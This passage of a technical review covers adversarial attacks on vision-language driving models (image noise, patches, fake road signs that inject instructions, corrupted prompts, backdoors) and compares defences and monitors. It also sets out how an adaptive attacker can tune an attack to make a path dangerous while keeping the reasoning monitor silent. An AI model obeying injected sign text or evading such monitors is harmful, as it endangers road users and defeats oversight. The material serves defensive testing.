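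Suppose a patch makes the car ahead appear 40 metres further away than it is. When that car is 20 metres away, a braking system that uses the same camera estimate calculates a distance of 60 metres and a time to collision of 6.8 seconds, so it doesn't brake. A system with its own radar measures 20 metres and brakes at full force. This example applies Chen and colleagues' braking rule to an invented error.

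The researchers tested emergency braking when it used compromised data, when it used an independent data source, and when it was switched off. The last case is realistic because some cars disable their factory emergency braking when the driver turns on added assistance software. The researchers changed the network's estimates by amounts based on earlier attacks instead of showing patches to a camera. This let them study the safety systems directly, but the results don't show how often a real patch would cause errors of that size.

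Chen and colleagues conclude that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking. Braking could also prevent some accidents caused by false steering, but attacks on steering remained harder to counter. An emergency braking system usually detects obstacles in front of the car, so it may not respond when the car runs a red light on an apparently empty road or drifts towards a drop at the edge.

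Limits on the car's commands also offer only partial protection. OpenPilot's safety check allows acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of up to 3.5 m/s². These limits can stop an attack from causing a violent manoeuvre, but a car can drive through a red light at constant speed without exceeding them. The braking limit may even make an emergency more dangerous, because a car braking from 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop at 3.5 m/s², compared with about 10 metres at 10 m/s². In their simulations, Chen and colleagues therefore gave emergency braking priority over the other safety systems.

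A human driver has independent senses and can recognise a false plan by glancing at the road. In the simulations, the driver intervened 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger, such as unexpected acceleration or a car that was too close. Highly alert drivers prevented notably more of the accidents caused by false steering.

The delay helps explain why steering attacks are difficult for the simulated driver to correct. The driver begins to react when the car is less than half a metre from a lane line. If the car drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it crosses the line within a second, well before the driver turns the wheel. The driver often has more time to respond when the car is getting too close to another vehicle.

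The attack can also affect drivers. If the collision warning uses the false camera estimate, it may come too late or not at all. Chen and colleagues simulated a driver who always follows fixed rules, so their results don't account for distraction or misplaced trust. Neither hardware trial measured a supervising driver's reaction, and a driverless taxi would have no one to intervene.

### From research vehicles to cars on sale

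None of the hardware trials by Zhang, Wang, Burbano and their colleagues used a production car that drives with a VLM. The results therefore don't show how often an attack would cause such a car to crash, with or without working safety systems.

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that commercial-grade systems already use planners related to the ones they attacked, naming Waymo's MotionDiffuser and NVIDIA's Cosmos. But the papers they cite are about predicting other vehicles' movements and generating artificial training data. These examples don't establish that a carmaker uses a vulnerable planner without further checks.

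OpenPilot is closer to everyday use, with more than 10,000 users and 100 million miles of driving, according to Chen and colleagues. However, they tested it in a simulator with artificial errors, and it has no language model. A better test of the danger in real cars would run a carmaker's complete system on a closed track, with its radar, map and emergency braking active. It would compare computed patches with harmless ones of the same size over many routes, and record collisions as well as the model's answers.

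## Choosing and testing defences

A defence can act on the input, the model, the written reasoning, the planned path or the vehicle, and where it acts limits what it can stop. A filter that removes noise from the camera image leaves a false road sign legible. Emergency braking with its own radar responds to an obstacle regardless of the model's plan, but it does not stop the car at a red light. The table combines published measurements with inferences from how each defence works.

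| Where it acts | Example | Attacks it may stop | Added delay | Likely cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Image purification | Pixel noise | One pass through an extra network | Lost image detail |
| Input | Spelling correction | Corrupted prompts | Almost none | Wrongly corrected words |
| Input | A judge for written signs | False signs | Two extra model calls | Ignored road signs |
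| Model | Adversarial training | Changes like those in training | None | Often lower accuracy |
| Written reasoning | Comparison with the path | Paths that contradict the text | 0.002 to 30 seconds in tests | Alarms about harmless mismatches |
| Planned path | Distance and map checks | Paths into occupied or forbidden areas | Small | Unnecessary braking |
| Vehicle | Independent emergency braking | Collisions with objects ahead | None | Occasional false braking |

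### Cleaning the camera image

Wang and colleagues tried eight defences against CAD, their black-box attack on camera images. JPEG compression discards fine detail, total variation minimisation reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, and median smoothing limits the influence of outlying values. NRP is a separate neural network trained to reconstruct the image without the attack's noise. The other four defences detect suspicious images, correct extreme outputs or add advice to the prompt.

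They express each gain as a percentage of the score under attack, which makes NRP's gain 14.25% on Dolphins. A more useful measure is the share of the lost score that a defence recovers:

(defended score − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score)

For NRP on Dolphins, the recovered share is (39.61 − 34.67) / (44.88 − 34.67), or 48%. The table gives the scores, with the recovered shares in brackets. A negative share means the defence made the score worse.

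| Defence | Dolphins | DriveLM | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 44.88 | 53.55 | 49.29 |
| CAD, no defence | 34.67 | 46.32 | 39.99 |
| Purification (NRP) | 39.61 (48%) | 46.74 (6%) | 47.47 (80%) |
| Median smoothing | 34.95 (3%) | 47.90 (22%) | 46.62 (71%) |
| JPEG compression | 31.80 (−28%) | 44.76 (−22%) | 42.35 (25%) |
| Total variation minimisation | 26.05 (−84%) | 44.24 (−29%) | 43.33 (36%) |
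| Detection | 35.17 (5%) | 47.92 (22%) | 45.28 (57%) |
| Correction of extreme outputs | 35.21 (5%) | 48.03 (24%) | 41.38 (15%) |
| Prompt asks for consistent reasoning | 35.28 (6%) | 46.86 (7%) | 42.00 (22%) |
| Prompt asks for safe driving | 35.60 (9%) | 46.75 (6%) | 44.53 (49%) |

Wang and colleagues call purification the most effective defence, which is true for Dolphins and LMDrive. On DriveLM, five other defences scored at least slightly higher. CAD did not lower DriveLM's accuracy on definite questions even without a defence, so the DriveLM scores are weak evidence about safety. On Dolphins, only NRP's gain exceeds the variation of about one point between runs.

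Using JPEG compression as a defence lowered Dolphins' score from 34.67 to 31.80. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost image detail, which is plausible because a distant traffic light covers few pixels and compression can blur it along with the noise. They could check this by compressing clean images, but their main results include no clean-image scores or running times for any of the defences.

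When the detector flagged an image in the test, the researchers replaced it with the clean original, which a car wouldn't have. A car would have to keep using an older frame, rely on other sensors or slow down, and each of these has its own risks. The replacement also hides false alarms, because swapping a clean image for an identical copy has no effect. If the detector had caught every attacked image, the scores would have returned to normal. They recovered only partly, which suggests that the detector caught the images responsible for about 5% of the damage on Dolphins, 22% on DriveLM and 57% on LMDrive.

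To correct extreme outputs, the researchers searched the answers for drastic manoeuvres and replaced them with milder ones. For LMDrive, they limited the steering and other controls. This defence would not stop the car from running a red light at constant speed, and it could cancel a sharp turn needed to avoid a pedestrian.

Adding safety advice to the prompt recovered about half of LMDrive's lost score. But in Hamid and colleagues' tests, harmless paraphrases changed the same model's score by 15 points, so the gain may come from the change in wording rather than the advice itself. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

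JPEG compression worked much better against an attack by Chang and colleagues, who used full access to Qwen2.5-VL to compute noise that made an image-editing assistant follow an attacker's plan. The attack succeeded in 94.2% of cases without a defence, 3.6% after compression and 2.9% after they reduced each colour to 16 brightness levels. The noise had to produce an exact sequence of editing commands, which a small disturbance can break, whereas CAD can succeed by making the answers worse in any way. The noise was also limited to smaller pixel changes, 16/255 compared with about 25/255 for CAD.

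They also tested noise designed with compression in mind. They added a term to the attack that penalises any difference between the altered image v′ and its compressed version:

L_rob = average of (v′ − JPEG(v′))² over all pixels

This term favours noise that compression leaves mostly intact. The attack's success rate after compression rose from 3.6% to 8.0%, which is still low. But the term only keeps the pixels similar and doesn't directly reward success after compression. An attacker who included compression in the whole calculation might do better.

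### Correcting the text input

Teymoorianfard and colleagues use a rule-based text normaliser for prompts with typing errors. It converts the text to lower case, deletes everything except letters and digits, and tidies the spaces. It then replaces misspelled words with the closest match in a small vocabulary and restores basic formatting. For example, "Trun LEFT!!" would become something like "Turn left".

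The normaliser lowered the overall success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say it adds almost no delay but give no measurement. They rejected using a language model to correct the text because it would be too slow. They also rejected a filter for improbable text because it needs a threshold and would discard an instruction instead of repairing it.

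The remaining 42.8% is surprisingly high for a prompt that is the same every time. If the normaliser had always restored the original prompt, each attempt would have been another run with clean text. Some of the remaining successes may come from randomness in Alpamayo's reasoning, and others from words too scrambled for the rules to recognise.

The rules correct the form of a text, so they do not stop a semantic attack, which changes its meaning. If an attacker replaces "turn left" with a correctly spelled "turn right", the normaliser leaves it unchanged. It also has no effect on altered images, patches or signs, because these reach the model through the camera. Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge both limits and did not test adaptive attacks. In such an attack, someone who knew the vocabulary could look for misspellings that the normaliser would "correct" to the wrong word.

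The small vocabulary could also cause errors without an attack. Correction might replace an unfamiliar street name with a similar common word, and deleting the decimal point could turn "2.5 km" into "25 km". If developers wrote the prompt in advance, the car can avoid these problems by loading a protected copy and ignoring every other version. Correction is more useful for navigation commands and passengers' requests, where the text changes.

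### Deciding which signs to obey

Chang and colleagues use three calls to the same model to tell real signs from false ones. In the first call, the model lists all the text and symbols in the image without planning. In the second, it uses this list, the user's instruction and examples of rules for the task to judge whether the text is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to redirect the task.

The third call produces the plan. If the judge classified the text as helpful, the software hides the user's instruction and the model plans from the text. If the judge classified it as misleading, the software tells the model to ignore the text and follow the user. The table shows both kinds of error before and after Chang and colleagues added this procedure, apparently for the image-editing task.

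| Model | Followed misleading text | Failed to follow helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 35.0% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 96.3% → 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 54.7% → 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 90.7% → 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 98.0% → 10.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% → 2.3% | 95.0% → 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 62.0% |

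The improvement is mostly in the right-hand column because most of the models already rarely followed misleading text. By comparison, a filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped GPT-4o from following any misleading text, but it also made the model miss all the helpful text.

Both added steps are necessary. With the list of text alone, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases instead of 5.5%, and Claude in 29.1% instead of 11.5%. Chang and colleagues' figures show that misleading behaviour increased for six of the seven models, although they write that this step moderately suppresses it. Drawing a model's attention to text can make it more likely to follow that text. With the judge alone, Gemini and Claude ignored almost all the helpful text.

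These results may not carry over to driving. In the image-editing task, all the helpful text was either a copyright warning or a request not to edit the picture, and the researchers adapted their prompts to each application. A judge model in a car would have to handle hundreds of kinds of sign, often several at once. The published procedure makes one decision about the text it finds, so it's unclear how it would treat a genuine "Road Closed" sign next to a false order to turn. Hiding the user's instruction is also a problem when a temporary "Keep left" sign is genuine, because the car still needs that instruction to reach its destination.

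The procedure works best when something visible contradicts the text. In a drone example, the judge rejected a rooftop sign's claim that it was safe to land there, because the roof was crowded with people. Nothing visible contradicts an order to turn left at an ordinary junction.

Text in the image can also influence the judge. When Chang and colleagues added a false claim that the task was complete, GPT-4o followed helpful text in 81% of cases, compared with 99% for plain text. They explain that the first call turns words in the picture into prompt text, which can act as a second injection. An adaptive attacker could search for wording that gets past all three calls, much as CHAI searches for a sign that works on one model.

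At Dolphins' usual speed, three calls in a row would take four seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres. Chang and colleagues suggest moving the first two steps to smaller models. A car could also skip those steps when it detects no unfamiliar text, although an attacker might then try to hide the text from the detector.

### Training the model to resist attacks

A defence inside the model avoids extra steps while the car is driving. In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. In the notation used earlier, with weights θ, correct answer y and loss L, they look for

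min over θ of the average of max L( f_θ(x + δ, t), y ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. If developers computed each attack in 50 steps, as Zhang and colleagues did, every training step would need about 51 gradient calculations instead of one. Using fewer attack steps takes less computation but gives the model weaker attacks to learn from. Wang and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because of the computation it requires and the scarcity of research on VLMs, although several of them had already published a version for end-to-end driving models.

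Developers can save compute by retraining only the image encoder, so that an altered image gets nearly the same embedding as the original. This would directly address CAD, *ADVEDM* and PhysPatch, which all work by changing the encoder's features. But developers would have to check that the new encoder still distinguishes small details, such as the colour of a distant light.

Both methods mainly protect against the kinds of changes that developers use in training. A model trained to resist noise of up to 0.1 per pixel may still fail against a conspicuous patch or an instruction written plainly on a sign. Robust training also often lowers accuracy on normal images, so carmakers should compare the original and retrained models on the same clean routes before they look at the results under attack.

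A certified defence provides a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the decision. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common decision. If the random noise has standard deviation σ and the winning decision has a probability of at least p, the decision is safe from any change whose overall length is less than

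R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the overall length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58. An attack that changes every value in a 336 × 336 colour image by 0.1 has a length of about 58, which is about 100 times R.

The guarantee also requires running the model many times. Even if all the copies led to the same decision, it would take about 300 of them to establish with 95% confidence that p is at least 99%. At Dolphins' speed, processing them one after another would take almost seven minutes. The method also relies on counting decisions from a fixed set, such as "brake" and "continue", so it does not apply directly to free text.

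Chang and colleagues claim that randomised smoothing gives their three-call procedure certified robustness, but their main text doesn't state how large a change the certificate covers. In their white-box tests, noise with a budget of 16/255 made the protected Qwen model follow misleading goals in 34 to 56% of cases. Any guarantee must therefore apply to weaker noise or a different version of the system. JPEG compression did much better against the same noise, so a car would need separate defences for noise and for signs.

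### Comparing the reasoning with the path

If a VLA writes that it will stay in its lane but outputs a path into the kerb, software can detect the contradiction without knowing its cause. *Drive the Thoughts* tests this idea on Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers ran the model in the AlpaSim simulator and hand-labelled 150 pairs of reasoning and path.

The comparison is useful only if the reasoning describes something the car should do. The researchers considered reasoning reliable if the scene supported it, the manoeuvre was safe and the stated reasons justified the manoeuvre. Of the 150 examples, 100 passed. In 43 of the 50 failures, the text included claims that the images didn't support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasoning about lane keeping was reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasoning about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42.

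They then built three monitors. The simplest translates the text and the path into labels such as "turn left" or "slow down" and checks whether they match. The other two use a separate AI model, the judge, to rate the match from 1 to 5, and raise an alarm if the score is 1 or 2. One of them gives the judge only the positions and speeds along the path.

The third monitor also uses a detailed map. For each possible route, it calculates the sideways distance eₖ of every waypoint from the centre of the lane, then selects the route with the smallest Σ eₖ². The judge receives these distances as well. In one example, Alpamayo's reasoning was to move slightly left around a rubbish bin. Without the map, the path would seem to contradict this reasoning, because the road bends right and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. Relative to its lane, the car did move left,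 from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

The researchers tested the monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning. The path contradicted the text in 26 pairs, and nine of the 100 paths were unsafe. The table shows how many pairs of each kind set off an alarm.

| Monitor and judge | Contradictory (of 26) | Consistent (of 74) | Unsafe path (of 9) | Safe path (of 91) | Median time |
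|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Path only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 | not measured |
| With map, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
| With map, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| With map, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| With map, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

The map helped every judge. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, 84% of the monitor's alarms were about real contradictions, and the monitor found 81% of all contradictions. As a safety alarm, however, it was wrong 18 times out of 25. In 14 of these cases it had correctly detected a contradiction, but the path was harmless. Even a monitor that detected contradictions perfectly would have raised 19 alarms about safe paths and only seven about unsafe ones.

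Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo produces a new path every tenth of a second. Qwen's answer would arrive long after the 6.4-second path had ended. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, is almost fast enough, but it flagged 42% of the safe paths. The researchers chose varied scenes rather than typical ones, so these rates could differ in everyday traffic.

Waiting for a second alarm reduces false alarms but misses more contradictions. On 92 pairs with enough history, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of Qwen's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of contradictions it found from 88% to 60%. Responding to a single alarm is acceptable if the software only records the event for later review, but not if every alarm makes the car brake.

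The monitor cannot detect an unsafe path that matches the reasoning. Two of the nine unsafe paths in the main test matched it, as did five of 15 in a separate set of dangerous scenes. The researchers had excluded 50 pairs with unreliable reasoning from the main test, and these contained eight more unsafe paths. In those pairs, a path could be dangerous because it followed a false sentence in the reasoning.

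An attack on the camera could make this blind spot much larger. If a VLA planned to accelerate because *ADVEDM* had removed a truck from the image, its reasoning and its path would still match. The judge receives the text, the path and the shape of the lanes, but not the camera image or the positions of other vehicles, so it has no evidence of the truck. An attacker who knew about the monitor could deliberately make the reasoning and the path wrong in the same way, as TRAP does with robot arms.

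The monitor is better suited to attacks that change the path but leave the text alone, including backdoors that produce harmless-looking reasoning with a dangerous action. The researchers tested it only on recorded pairs without attacks, so its detection rate for these attacks is unknown. They also had humans decide which reasoning was reliable, which a car would have to do automatically.

### Checking the path and the vehicle

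A check that ignores the model's words can catch errors even when the model's reasoning and planned path agree. *Drive the Thoughts* describes two such approaches from earlier research. One uses formal rules for safe distances and speeds. The other predicts how surrounding vehicles will move, compares these predictions with the planned path and hands control to a simpler backup system if it detects danger.

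The researchers' comparison included a simple proximity check, which raises an alarm if another road user is in the area ahead that the car could reach within two seconds. At 50 km/h, this area is about 28 metres long and widens by up to 6 metres on each side. The check caught four of the nine unsafe paths but also raised alarms for 33 of the 91 safe ones, probably because cars often drive this close together in normal traffic.

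They call this check a simple baseline. AlpaSim doesn't provide the state of traffic lights or the position of physical barriers, which more advanced monitors need. The result therefore doesn't show that path checks in general are worse than comparing the path with the reasoning.

A path check needs its own measurements, like the emergency braking in Chen and colleagues' tests. If it gets its list of vehicles from the attacked camera network, the truck missing in *ADVEDM* will also be missing from that list.

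The car also needs a safe response to every alarm. Stopping is reasonable in front of a closed road but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. If the car always stops when a defence raises an alarm, an attacker can stop it by triggering the alarm, without having to control its path.

### A test protocol

Before running any attack, testers should measure how the defence affects normal driving. They can drive the same routes in the same traffic with and without the defence, and count unnecessary stops, missed signs and late reactions. This takes many trials, because a monitor that raises no false alarms in 300 independent decisions could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it checks ten plans a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

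Even a low false-alarm rate matters because attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target one plan in 100,000, and a defence blocks 80% of these attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary plans. It would block about 1,250 ordinary plans for every attack it blocked. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a false alarm slows the car slightly or makes it brake hard.

The attack tests should assume that the attacker knows the defence. For an image filter, testers should compute the noise through the filter and the driving model together. If the filter has no useful gradient, they can replace it with a similar function that does, or estimate the gradient from queries. For Chang and colleagues' procedure, they should search for signs that succeed after all three calls. For a monitor that compares text and path, they should minimise

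L_attack = L_path + λ · L_alarm

where L_path is low when the path is dangerous and L_alarm is low when the monitor stays silent. Testers can vary λ to find attacks that achieve both.

Evaluators also need to check that their adaptive attacks are strong enough. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the defence, and a much larger perturbation budget should bring its success rate close to 100%. If it doesn't, the attack's optimisation has probably got stuck, and a low success rate is not evidence of a good defence. Tests with random noise, harmless signs and repeated clean runs show how many failures would occur without an attack.

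The same tests should measure delay, because a correct warning can arrive too late. Testers should report slow cases as well as the typical time. With the map-based monitor, DeepSeek's median response time was 3.75 seconds, but 5% of its verdicts took at least 12.3 seconds. The simulator should keep the car moving while the defence runs.

Testers should base the main result on closed-loop drives with and without the attack, each run with and without the defence. They should count collisions, red-light violations and departures from the road separately from route completion. A driving score alone could make a defence look bad because the car stopped safely, or good because the car finished more of the route.

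Testers should set aside some models, routes and attacks until the defence is finished. NRP recovered 80% of the lost score on LMDrive but only 6% on DriveLM, so a carmaker that had tested it only on LMDrive would have greatly overestimated it. Testers should also hold back some sign wordings, printed patterns and new versions of the driving model, since each update can change how the model responds to both the attack and the defence.
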